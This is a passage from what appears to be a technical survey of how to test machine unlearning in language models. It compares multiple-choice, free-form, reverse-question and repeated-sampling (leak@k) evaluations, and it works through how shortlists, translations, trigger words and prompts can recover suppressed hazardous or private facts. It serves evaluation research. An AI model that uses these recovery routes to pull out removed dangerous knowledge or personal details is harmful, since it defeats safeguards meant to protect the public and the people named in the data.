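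A model can also score poorly on multiple-choice questions but still give some correct free-form answers. Fan and colleagues repeated the NPO and RMU comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, where RMU lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 32%. That is only seven points above guessing, and below the roughly 40% that a much weaker model scored after training on filtered data. Yet the RMU model's entailment score was 0.34, so a fair share of its free-form answers still agreed with the original model's. This is the reverse of prompt-induced retrieval, since the model often fails to pick the correct answer from the options but can still produce some answers without seeing them.

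Without a reference model's score, it is unclear how much of the 0.34 comes from leftover dangerous knowledge. The entailment judge may also make mistakes, and the sample answers in the prompt might help the model.

In other cases the model has actually lost knowledge, but the loss extends well beyond the dangerous facts. Li and colleagues saw signs of this with their steering method, which preserved accuracy on MMLU's college biology and computer science questions but greatly lowered it on virology and computer security.

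Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, measured this damage with safe questions on subjects close to WMDP's. GPT-5.2 wrote 100 questions for biology and 100 for cybersecurity, but a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. These are some of the biology results.

| Model and method | WMDP-Bio | Safe neighbouring questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 69.1% | 100% | 60.1% |
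| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0% | 26% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 29.5% | 36% | 49.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.9% | 98% | 58.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7% | 47% | 57.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 25.3% | 26% | 42.3% |

After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr loses only one point on MMLU but correctly answers about half as many of the safe biology questions as before. Most of this damage doesn't show up on MMLU because few of its questions cover subjects closely related to the unlearned material.

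In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in written answers. They tested the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released. They generated harmless questions from keywords in WMDP's biology documents and removed any that could be answered from those documents, leaving 105. A judge model graded the replies from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 after. Nearly 46% of the replies got a 1, which usually meant the answer was incomplete or unintelligible. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%, and the MT-Bench score from 7.26 to 6.96.

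Ko and colleagues also trained another model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. Of the replies to the resulting 75 questions, 98.7% scored 1. This proves such failures exist but not that they are common, because the search kept only questions that had produced the worst replies.

An unintelligible answer is a loss for someone with an ordinary question about virology, but it is weaker evidence that the facts have left the weights. Li and colleagues looked for the facts by training simple classifiers to predict the right answer from their unlearned models' activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance on questions they hadn't trained on. This is consistent with removal, but the unlearning method works by changing those same activations, so it may have left the facts in a form that a simple classifier couldn't read.

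### Ranking the methods

How a method should rank depends on the developer's goal. Li and colleagues want the knowledge gone even if someone gets past a refusal. By that standard, OBU on Qwen has largely failed, because the model still picks nearly as many right answers as before, which could help someone who already has a shortlist. If the goal is only to make the model refuse direct requests more often, OBU did well, but accuracy would not show this.

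Low accuracy on dangerous questions counts as successful unlearning only if the model still writes properly and can answer harmless questions on related subjects. Tests for damage have to include writing tasks, as the results for NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B illustrate.

| Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy (lower means more forgetting) | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP entailment score (lower means more forgetting) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
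| MMLU | 72% | 76% |
| GSM8K, school maths problems with written solutions | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval, following written instructions | 14% | 45% |

RMU forgets more when forgetting is measured by accuracy, while NPO forgets more when it is measured by entailment. The differences are small, and another training run might change them. MMLU scores do little to explain why the ranking changes. NPO scores only four points lower than RMU on MMLU, so both models would meet a 70% minimum.

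The GSM8K results suggest an explanation. The NPO model solves essentially none of these maths problems, which have nothing to do with dangerous biology. A model that struggles this much to write an answer would probably get a low entailment score even if it still knew the biology, so NPO's lead on free answers can't be taken as evidence of better forgetting. RMU's lead on multiple choice is also doubtful as evidence, because its free answers still contain some of the information that its multiple-choice results suggest it has lost.

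The same unlearning method can rank differently from one experiment to another. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, RMU left a Llama-3 8B model with 27% on WMDP's biology questions and 60% on MMLU. Diamant and colleagues also applied RMU to a Llama-3 8B model and got 25% on WMDP, but only 40% on MMLU. The two results would look almost the same if judged by WMDP accuracy alone. The models may not have been identical versions, and the settings probably differed.

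## Testing the same fact in several formats

Many of these comparisons varied more than the format. Ronchetti, for example, counted refusals on one set of requests and measured accuracy on another, so the two results could differ because the facts differed. A cleaner design takes one fact and varies only the question. Joshi and colleagues did this in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations* (2024) by recasting TOFU's facts about invented authors in other formats.

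### Scientific claims in four formats

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) applies the same design to findings from real papers, which a model may keep repeating after a journal retracts the paper. Its main experiment covers 170 claims from computer science papers in Dolma, a text collection used to train the open OLMo models. One claim is that fine-tuning a certain model on English job titles makes it better at ranking skills for English titles but worse for titles in other languages.

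They prepared two questions about each claim in each of four formats, and kept those that OLMo-3-7B could already answer:

- True/false questions state the claim or a false version of it.
- Multiple-choice questions list four possible findings.
- Fill-in-the-blank questions leave a gap in the claim.
- Assertion–reason questions give the claim and a possible reason for it. The model has to judge whether each is true and whether the reason explains the claim.

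They then split the questions into two sets of 536 about the same claims, made the model unlearn the first set, and tested it on both. If unlearning removed the claims themselves, the model should fail the second set too. The table shows the share of wrong answers after unlearning with either gradient difference or NPO plus a retain-set term.

| Format | Errors from guessing | Gradient difference: first set | Gradient difference: second set | NPO: first set | NPO: second set |
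|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 50% | 67.3% | 0.0% | 34.7% | 1.0% |
| Assertion–reason | at least 67% | 50.6% | 17.6% | 18.8% | 8.8% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 50% | 38.6% | 17.3% | 19.7% | 27.6% |
| Multiple choice | 75% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

Unlearning barely changed OLMo's accuracy on the second set, which was 89.2% before unlearning, 88.2% after gradient difference and 89.6% after NPO. Most of the errors in those columns were therefore probably there from the start. The model had learned to get particular questions wrong but still knew the claims.

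Paul and colleagues conclude that true/false and assertion–reason questions are the easiest to forget, but the true/false results suggest that the model may simply have learned to favor one answer. Each pair in their printed sample questions contains one true statement and one false one. If the first set contained mostly true statements, unlearning it would have taught the model to answer "false", producing many errors on that set and none on the second. Unlearning the second set reversed the pattern, with 49.5% errors on that set and 1.0% on the first. The paper doesn't say how the statements were divided, but the 67% error rate on the first set is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and a model that had merely lost the claims shouldn't do worse than guessing.

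On the assertion–reason questions, the unlearned models often judged both statements correctly but denied that the reason (R) explained the assertion (A). Paul and colleagues think the links between facts had degraded, but the models may just have learned to avoid the answer "R explains A".

None of the four formats in the study by Paul and colleagues tested recall, including fill-in-the-blank. The sample fill-in-the-blank items print two candidate answers in brackets after the blank, so the model only has to choose between them. Paul and colleagues group this format with multiple choice as relatively resistant to unlearning. If it did test recall, that result would be awkward for the idea that unlearned models can recognise facts they can't recall, because a recall test should be among the first to fail. But only multiple choice resisted. Guessing would give 50% errors on fill-in-the-blank,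 and with gradient difference the model went 77% of the way to that level on the first set, compared with 20% of the way to the guessing level on multiple choice. For NPO the figures are 39% and 7%.

In a small follow-up, Paul and colleagues did test free answers, using 50 open questions. The model's loss on the reference answers rose from 1.39 to 2.59 after unlearning with gradient difference. If that loss is a per-token average, each token became about 3.3 times less likely on average. They give no figure for open questions about retained claims, so the rise could reflect general damage to the model.

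Unlearning sometimes carried over to new questions. On medical claims, NPO with a retain-set term lowered Llama-3-8B's score on the second set of questions from 56.5% to 15.4%, although training used only the first set. The model's scores on the retained questions rose, but its MMLU score fell from 64.8% to 47.3%. Guessing would earn 50% on true/false questions and blanks, so a score of 15.4% also suggests that the model was avoiding the right answers or giving replies that matched none of them.

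### Giving the model a way to decline

The tests that varied the position of the added "I don't know" option showed that a model doesn't necessarily choose it for its meaning. *Unlearners Can Lie* also includes a control that keeps the option in fifth place but replaces its text with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California". A model that chooses "I don't know" for its meaning should hardly ever choose the irrelevant sentence.

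These results are for a model with 8 billion weights on WMDP's biology questions. The paper calls the model Llama 3 in one place and Qwen 3 in another. SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no fixed reference model.

| Model | Accuracy with four options | Chooses "I don't know" | Chooses the irrelevant sentence | Declines open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1% | 12.1% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
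| Refusal training | 70.7% | 9.8% | 1.9% | 15.0% |
| NPO | 27.7% | 71.0% | 71.1% | 0.2% |
| SimNPO | 28.4% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 0.0% |

The original model chose "I don't know" five times as often as the option about the weather, so it was responding to the words. The NPO model chose the two options equally often and almost never declined to answer an open question, so its 71% doesn't measure its knowledge.

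Refusal training made the model decline open questions more than twice as often. But when the model picked from a list of answers, it chose "I don't know" slightly less often than before and kept nearly all its accuracy. A model that had lost the facts should have declined more often in both formats, so this one had apparently learned to refuse only when it had to write an answer.

*Unlearners Can Lie* also presents questions in seven layouts, including one with an extra line break, one with lower-case letters, and two that label the options with Greek letter names. The paper reports that SimNPO's "I don't know" rate had a standard deviation of 49.46 percentage points across layouts. A model that always chose "I don't know" in four layouts and never in the other three would average 57.14% with a standard deviation of 49.49 points. SimNPO's figures are almost identical, so its choice seems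 to have depended entirely on the layout. The original model's rate also varied, with a standard deviation of 23.67 points, so instability after unlearning has to be compared with the instability before it.

Refusals in free answers can be just as fragile. After RMU followed by refusal training, a model declined 63% of open questions. When testers then asked whether it was really sure it didn't know, only 26% of the questions counted as declined in both rounds. But the follow-up asked only for "yes" or "no", so the model could withdraw its refusal without stating the fact. The test measures how firmly a model refuses, and a model that refuses firmly can still know the fact.

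### Crediting only what the model adds

Some questions contain the fact and ask for something connected with it. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, test 25 facts about the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, each in three ways:

- Direct questions name the topic and ask for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.
- Indirect questions ask for the same fact without the name, for instance by referring to the disaster of January 1986.
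- Reverse questions state the fact and ask for the topic, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

A judge grading replies to the reverse question should give credit only for the name "Challenger", not for repeating "73 seconds", because the question supplied the number. The judge therefore needs to see the question as well as the reply. Shah and colleagues apparently didn't show their judge the questions in their Harry Potter experiment.

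Peleg and colleagues reword each question in 15 ways and count a fact as known if the model reveals it in response to any version. The table shows how many of the 25 facts Llama-3.2-3B revealed after unlearning that used only direct questions.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 23 | 23 | 25 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| NPO | 4 | 7 | 23 |
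| RMU | 1 | 20 | 25 |

On direct questions alone, RMU seems to have removed nearly everything. Indirect questions recover most of it, even though they contain neither the fact nor a list of options. The word "Challenger" probably explains the difference. Peleg and colleagues also asked the RMU model ten harmless questions containing that word, including one about the Dodge Challenger car, and got gibberish every time. When they wrote the word in lower case, the model produced readable answers. RMU had apparently trained the model to produce gibberish in response to the name, which appears in the direct questions but not in the other two kinds. Researchers comparing formats therefore need to track which names appear in each prompt, or they may measure the effect of a trigger word.

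The reverse results may overstate how many facts a model kept. All 25 reverse questions have essentially the same answer, so a model that can still link a shuttle disaster to Challenger could get nearly all of them right. It wouldn't need to remember the 73 seconds, because "space shuttle" and "broke apart" leave very few possible answers. NPO's 23 out of 25 shows that the model could still name the disaster, but not how many of the 23 facts it had kept.

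The gap also depends on what the training covers. When Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions to the forget set and used a much more varied retain set, the number of facts the NPO model revealed fell from 23 to 0 on reverse questions and from 7 to 3 on direct and indirect questions. The RMU model still revealed 24 facts on reverse questions.

### Asking more than once

Testers usually record only one free-form answer, generated with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. A chatbot normally samples its tokens instead, so it sometimes gives a less likely answer. The leak@k metric measures how much unlearned information the model reveals when someone asks it the same question $k$ times.

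*Leak@k*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, defines it as follows. Let $S_1, \dots, S_k$ be the scores of $k$ independently sampled answers, each from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (the full answer). Then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right],$$

which is the expected score of the most revealing answer. If each answer is simply right or wrong and is right with probability $p$, this becomes

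$$\text{leak@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

To estimate it, a tester can draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ that reveal the fact, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If 3 of 200 answers name Trieste, a random selection of 64 will include at least one of them 69% of the time. Calculating this chance from all 200 answers gives a steadier estimate than drawing 64 once and checking whether any of them name Trieste.

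Repeated sampling narrows the gap between free answers and multiple choice, because any answer with a probability above zero is likely to appear in a large enough sample. In the earlier invented example of refusal training, the model always picked Trieste from the list but had only a 0.09% probability of giving it as a free answer. Greedy decoding would never produce it. The probability of Trieste appearing at least once would be about 11% in 128 sampled answers and about 60% in 1,000.

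Even a model without the fact can meet that requirement. Suppose a model has no information about Marta Oduya and names one of fifty Italian towns at random. It says Trieste, the correct answer, 2% of the time, which gives it a leak@128 of 92%. A model that retains the fact but usually refuses to answer scores only 11%. The two models differ in how often they name the right town relative to a wrong one. The model that retains the fact says Trieste about seven times as often as Genoa, while the guessing model says both equally often.

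The same problem shows up in the results of *Leak@k*, which tested a Llama model with about 1 billion weights on TOFU. *Leak@k* drew 200 answers to each question and scored them by entailment. The paper's own method, RULE, is used here with gradient difference. It samples answers during unlearning and adds any leaking answers to the forget set.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
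| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The retrained reference model scores 0.622 without having seen the forgotten authors, so NPO's score of 0.745 doesn't mean that three quarters of the facts survived. The relevant measure is the share of the original model's lead over the reference that remains after unlearning. NPO keeps 31% of that lead with one answer, 40% with 16 and 47% with 128, so repeated sampling does bring out knowledge that a single answer misses. Gradient difference keeps 77% with one answer and 81% with 128.

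RULE's score is far below the reference model's. That may suit a developer who wants the answer never to appear, but a model that never learned the facts would score higher, because it would guess many of the answers in 128 tries.

Sampling probably recovers forgotten answers because many unlearning methods mainly affect the start of an answer. In an example from *Leak@k*, once the model happens to sample the first token of a forgotten answer, it produces the rest with high confidence. An experiment by Peleg and colleagues fits this explanation. Their method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse even after it has written part of the old answer, and it left none of the 25 Challenger facts recoverable. When they trained the model to refuse only at the start, 12 were recoverable.

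Measured leakage depends heavily on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens, and top-p limits its choices to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than $p$. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely rose with the number of answers, even at a high temperature. At that setting, if the most likely token has a probability above 20%, it is the only one the model can choose, so when that token begins a refusal, the model can't start any other answer. A low leak@k at that setting therefore shows little about what the model would say with fewer restrictions.

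Repeated sampling also doesn't help when a model can't write coherently. On WMDP's open questions, the NPO model produced gibberish and scored zero no matter how many answers the testers sampled. With multiple choice, repetition can overstate what a model knows, because a model that picks letters at random will pick the right one at least once in eight tries 90% of the time.

### A protocol for one fact

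Suppose a developer has taught a model about Marta Oduya and other invented novelists, and then unlearned the facts about her. To find out what happened to Trieste, a tester needs three models: the original, the unlearned model, and a reference trained on the other novelists only. All three answer these questions:

1. *Open question.* "Where did Marta Oduya grow up?" The tester draws 200 answers with no top-p limit and counts every city named.
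2. *Indirect question.* "In which city did the author of *The Salt Ledger* grow up?" This leaves out her name, in case the name has become a trigger. It works only if the original model can identify the author of this invented novel.
3. *Blank.* "Marta Oduya grew up in ____." The tester prints no candidates.
4. *Reverse question.* "Which of the novelists grew up in Trieste?" Only her name earns credit.
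5. *Choice.* The tester lists Trieste, Genoa, Bari and Naples in all 24 orders, and records the log-probability of each city as well as the model's choice.
6. *Choice with a way out.* The tester adds "I don't know" in varying positions, then replaces it with an irrelevant sentence.

The tester also asks the same kinds of questions about a novelist in the retain set, and shows the model the list of answers without the question to see whether Trieste stands out. Suppose these are the main results.

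| Measure | Original | Unlearned | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers naming Trieste, out of 200 | 188 | 3 | 4 |
| Open answers naming Genoa, out of 200 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Orders in which the model chooses Trieste, out of 24 | 24 | 21 | 7 |
| Open answers right about the retained novelist, out of 200 | 186 | 181 | 185 |

The unlearned model generates "Trieste" no more often than the reference model does, but selects it from the list three times as often. It still answers questions about the retained novelist well, so the pattern suggests suppression.

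With one fact, this could still be luck. A model that knows nothing about her may happen to prefer Trieste to the other three cities in every order, and its favourite has a one-in-four chance of being right. Testing all 24 orders doesn't rule this out because they all test the same preference. If the tester repeats the protocol with ten unrelated facts, the chance that the model picks the right option every time by luck is about one in a million. The reference model's score on the same ten questions shows whether the right options were easy to guess.

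The next table gives the most reasonable reading of each pattern over many facts. "Level" means close to the reference model's score.

| Free answers | Choice from a list | Retained facts | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Level | As before | Erased, as far as these tests can show |
| Level or below | Above | As before | Suppressed: the model can choose the fact but rarely states it |
| Above | Level or below | As before | Suppressed in lists only |
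| Above | Above | As before | Suppressed at most: the model can still state the fact |
| Level or below | Far below, even when the model has to choose a city | As before | Suppressed: the model probably recognises the answer and avoids it |
| Below | Level or below | Much worse | Damaged: the low scores say little about the fact |
| Below | Above | Much worse | Damaged, with signs that the fact survives |
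| Original and reference score alike | Original and reference score alike | Any | Undecided: the questions don't detect the fact |

Results are also inconclusive when there is no reference model, as with most facts from pre-training. The tester can ask about invented people of the same kind to estimate how often guessing succeeds, but that estimate leaves out what a model could infer about a real person from the rest of its training data.

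Further training can overturn a finding of "erased". Peleg and colleagues unlearned 100 facts on four topics from Llama-3.2-3B, then trained the model on the retain set, which contains none of those facts. The number of unlearned facts it revealed rose from 38 to 62 after gradient difference, from 35 to 51 after NPO, and from 8 to 11 after JensUn++. They had no reference model to train the same way, so some of the rise may come from the model answering more often, including by guessing. In the Oduya example, the tester could give the unlearned model and the reference the same extra training on other novelists. If only the unlearned model then starts to name Trieste, it still contained the fact before the extra training.

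## What a model gives away by confirming a fact

Suppose an unlearned model never states that Marta Oduya grew up in Trieste but still picks Trieste from a list. How much this matters depends on why the developer wanted the information removed. If the aim was to protect her privacy, it matters because people with a few guesses can still use the model to test them. If it was a false rumour, the developer may care only that the model no longer states it.

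The purpose of the removal also determines what the model may still confirm. Triantafillou and colleagues treat privacy requests and the removal of particular copyrighted texts as untraining, so the model should behave like one that never saw those documents. If Oduya's brother mentions their childhood in Trieste in an interview that stays in the training data, a perfectly untrained model may still pick Trieste. Removing dangerous knowledge requires unlearning the whole subject, so it has failed if facts survive because they also appear in documents outside the forget set.

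### Testing guesses about a person

Imagine that someone wants to know where Oduya grew up, perhaps to get past a security question on her account, and has narrowed it down to Trieste, Genoa, Bari and Naples. If all four are equally likely, the odds on Trieste are 1 to 3. The unlearned model picks Trieste. Suppose it is right 80% of the time on such questions and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong cities. It would then pick Trieste 80% of the time if Trieste were right, and 6.7% of the time if the right answer were, say, Genoa. The new odds are

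$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2/3} = \frac{1}{3} \times 12 = 4,$$

or 4 to 1 in favour. A single answer has raised the probability from 25% to 80%.

The factor of 12 also applies when the snooper already favours one city. If Genoa starts at 70% and the other three cities at 10% each, the model's choice of Trieste moves the odds of Trieste versus Genoa from 1:7 to 12:7. Trieste becomes the most likely city, at 57%.

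Leftover knowledge may account for only part of that factor. If a model never trained on Oduya's data scored 40% on the same kind of list, its choice would multiply the odds by 2, and leftover knowledge would account for the remaining factor of 6. The right city also has to be on the list. If the snooper is only half sure that it is, and the model picks at random when it isn't, the model's choice of Trieste raises the probability that Trieste is right to only 40%.

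*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) measured how much a list of candidates helps an attacker, using models that had not undergone unlearning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on three text datasets containing personal details. The attacker saw a sentence with a detail blanked out, tried each candidate in the gap, and chose the one that made the whole sentence most probable. Without a list, the attacker had to get candidate names from the model.

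| Training text | Right name, no list | Right detail from 100 candidates | Right detail from 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | 18.3% | 70.1% | 51.0% |
| Emails from the company Enron | 12.7% | 50.5% | 34.1% |
| Reviews of health-care providers | 1.7% | 28.3% | 15.6% |

For the court cases, using the model to choose among 100 candidates raises the odds of picking the right one from 1 to 99 to about 2.3 to 1, a factor of more than 200. Without a list, the main difficulty was finding the right candidate. The attack collected names from 64 passages sampled from the model, but the right name was often not among them. When it was, the attack chose it about 70% of the time.

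The researchers left out details that GPT-2 could already predict before fine-tuning, so the scores reflect what it learned from the private text. But they drew the wrong candidates at random from other personal details in that text, and many probably fitted the sentence badly. Four plausible guesses from a snooper would be harder for the model to tell apart.

The researchers also trained models with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect the result. On the court cases, this cut the success rate for recovering names to 0.55% without a list and 8.3% with a list of 100 candidates. The rate with a list was still eight times what guessing would achieve.

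A shortlist is one way to reach a fact that a model doesn't state. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, call such ways "access paths", which also include paraphrases, translations and deliberate attacks. A model shows "behavioral forgetting" if it appears to have forgotten the fact on one set of test questions. They argue that privacy requires "information inaccessibility", meaning that nobody can recover the fact by any of a stated range of access paths.

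Their evidence comes from translations of TOFU's questions about fictitious authors. They unlearned the facts from Llama 3 in English, using a method that finds and removes the part of the weights associated with the forget set. The model then passed TOFU's truth-ratio test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi in its own script. When they unlearned the facts in Hindi instead, the forgetting didn't carry over consistently to the other languages. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, since bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of a sample of 400 Hindi items.

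General damage can also make a model differ from the reference, so failing this test doesn't prove that a Hindi speaker could get the facts out of the model. In the English results, gradient ascent reduced the model's general usefulness to zero and made it match the reference less well than before unlearning. Lizzo and Heck also report that models unlearned in this way are generally less useful in native-script Hindi, so damage may explain part of the failure there.

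Researchers have proposed that privacy benchmarks test a model with the original questions, then with other ways of asking for the same facts, and finally with deliberate attempts to recover them. They didn't test multiple choice, but a list of answer options in the prompt fits their definition of an access path. They acknowledge that a model could pass all these tests and still retain the information.

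### Recognising a text from training

A model's choice can also reveal what was in its training data. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use this idea to test whether a model was trained on a copyrighted book. They take a passage from the book, have Claude 2 paraphrase it three times, and ask the model being tested which of the four versions is the original. They repeat the question with the options in all 24 orders.

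They do this for about 34 passages per book and compare the model's average score with its average on books published in 2023 or later, which it can't have trained on. A clearly higher score suggests that the older book was in the training data. The next table shows the results for older books that two commercial models may have trained on.

| Task | ChatGPT | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a passage from its first 32 tokens | 1.4% | 8.0% |
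| Fill in a missing name or noun | 31.1% | 38.7% |
| Pick the original from four versions | 72.0% | 73.4% |

These models recognise far more than they can reproduce, as unlearned models often do. Some of the difference may come from refusals, since chat models sometimes decline to recite books. Ten people averaged only 34% on the multiple-choice task and did better on the newer books than the older ones. Duarte and colleagues take this as a sign that the original text from the older books isn't simply easy to spot, though some of the ten weren't native English speakers.

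Later work found that the right baseline for this test can be far above 25%. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) applied the test to 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*. On books published after each model's training data ended, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original 31% of the time, GPT-4o Mini 57%, and GPT-4o 78%. A strong model can apparently tell an author's prose from Claude's paraphrases without having seen either, so only the difference between older and newer books is evidence.

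GPT-4o did show such a difference on text behind the publisher's paywall. Its scores separated older from newer books with an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The uncertainty range is wide, from 0.60 to 0.96, because the comparison used only 24 books, five of them newer. Rosenblat and colleagues found that two of the five had been partly available online before the cutoff, which may have made the difference look smaller than it was. (O'Reilly, one of the three authors, runs the publisher.) For single paragraphs, the AUC was only 0.64. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) also reports weak results from adapting DE-COP to single passages.

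Older and newer books may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed this for BookMIA, a collection of book passages that researchers use to evaluate such tests. They trained a simple classifier on the words in the passages, without using a language model. It separated likely training books from newer ones with an AUC of 0.914, while the best published method that used a language model reached 0.880.

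DE-COP's own collection took 90 of its 165 books from the BookMIA list, and Das and colleagues expect it to have the same flaw, although they didn't test it. DE-COP is partly protected because each passage is compared only with paraphrases of itself, so a recent date or topic can't reveal which version is the original. Older prose might still be easier to distinguish from a modern paraphrase. But GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff as GPT-4o, showed almost no difference between the older and newer O'Reilly books (AUC 0.56). It is a smaller model, though, so it may have memorised less or missed such cues.

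A developer who stops a model from reciting a book may therefore leave evidence that the model trained on it. In a dispute over training data, that evidence could matter to the publisher as much as recitation. A patient could also be harmed if a model recognised a passage from a clinic's records, because the patient's presence in those records is private. This kind of test has little value for dangerous knowledge, though, because a model could show no sign of having trained on the forget-set documents and still know the subject from other documents, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out.

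### Choosing between dangerous options

Someone planning an attack gains less from a correct choice than from a full answer, because they first have to work out the options. The saving can still be large. Suppose a plan involves ten decisions with four options each, and the only other way to find the right option is to try them one by one. In random order, that takes 2.5 tries per decision on average, or 25 in all. If the person starts with the choice of a model that is right 80% of the time, each decision takes

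$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$$

tries, or 14 in all. With a model that is right 48% of the time, the total is about 20. That is roughly the accuracy that Ronchetti's unlearned Qwen kept on cybersecurity questions while its compliance with harmful requests collapsed.

If the person can't test anything and has to trust the model on all ten decisions, the chance of getting every one right is 11% at 80% accuracy and about 1 in 1,500 at 48%, assuming the model's errors are independent. Guessing would succeed about once in a million attempts.

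The value of a confirmation depends on how hard it is to list the candidate answers. Anyone can list Italian cities, and a patient attacker could show the model all of them, four at a time. Listing four workable approaches to a hard technical problem takes expertise, although another model might be able to supply them.

A refusal can give information away too. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) warn that when a model refuses to explain a chemical recipe, a malicious user learns that the recipe may be worth pursuing. The same can happen with personal facts. If a model denies that Oduya grew up in Genoa, Bari or Naples but refuses to discuss Trieste, the user can infer that Oduya grew up in Trieste.

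### When suppressing the answer is enough

For a football rumour like those in *OFFSIDE*, leftover recognition does much less harm. A model that never produces the rumour unprompted won't spread it to people who haven't heard it. But it could still confirm the rumour to someone who has heard it and asks whether it is true. A true/false question tests for that more directly than a multiple-choice question listing four clubs.

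Suppression can also be a reasonable goal for copyrighted text. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that US copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts. A model that can discuss a book but no longer recites it may therefore be acceptable. They also point out that an output filter has to recognise protected material to block it, so some part of the system needs the ability that unlearning is supposed to remove. Filters are also limited because no formula can settle when two works are similar enough to infringe.

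Even privacy law sometimes accepts suppression. In 2019, the European Union's highest court ruled that Google had to remove certain links from its EU versions' results for searches on a person's name. Google didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying information. It had to prevent people in the EU from reaching the links through those searches, or at least "seriously discourage" them. Bogen and colleagues consider output suppression the closest match to this idea of a right to be forgotten.

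By that standard, a model that doesn't state where Oduya grew up without being asked might be enough. The shortlist is a harder case, because the question contains her name and a correct choice does little to discourage the person asking. If her complaint is that a company trained on her data without consent, suppression may not address it, however little the model reveals.

### Facts that the prompt supplies

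Even perfectly removing a fact from a model can't stop the model from using that fact when a user provides it. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with a developer who wants a model to know nothing about tigers. The model still knows what a cat is and what "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would damage what the model knows about zebras.

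"UnUnlearning: Unlearning Is Not Sufficient for Content Regulation in Advanced Generative AI" uses the term "ununlearning" for reintroducing unlearned knowledge through the prompt, such as by describing a tiger to a model that has unlearned what tigers are. This works just as well on a model that never trained on tigers. No unlearning method can be expected to do better than such a model, so the paper concludes that developers also need to filter prompts and replies, and that those filters will probably be imperfect too.

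The argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and does not address privacy. Bogen and colleagues give a privacy example in which a user enters a person's address and demographic details, and a model retrained without that person's data infers their health status from what it learned about similar people.

The argument's strength depends on how much the user has to supply. One sentence can define a tiger, but the missing piece of a weapon design might be the hardest part to obtain. Unlearning can still hinder people who don't have that piece, at least until they find a document containing it to paste into the prompt.

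A list of options, by contrast, includes the fact without marking it as true, so a model that never saw Oduya's data has no good reason to choose Trieste over Genoa. But if the prompt states that she grew up in Trieste, the same model can work out that she lived near the Adriatic. A tester can check where such an answer comes from by changing the city in the prompt. If the prompt says she grew up in Genoa and the model switches to the Ligurian Sea, it is following the prompt, and the answer is no evidence either way about what unlearning left behind.
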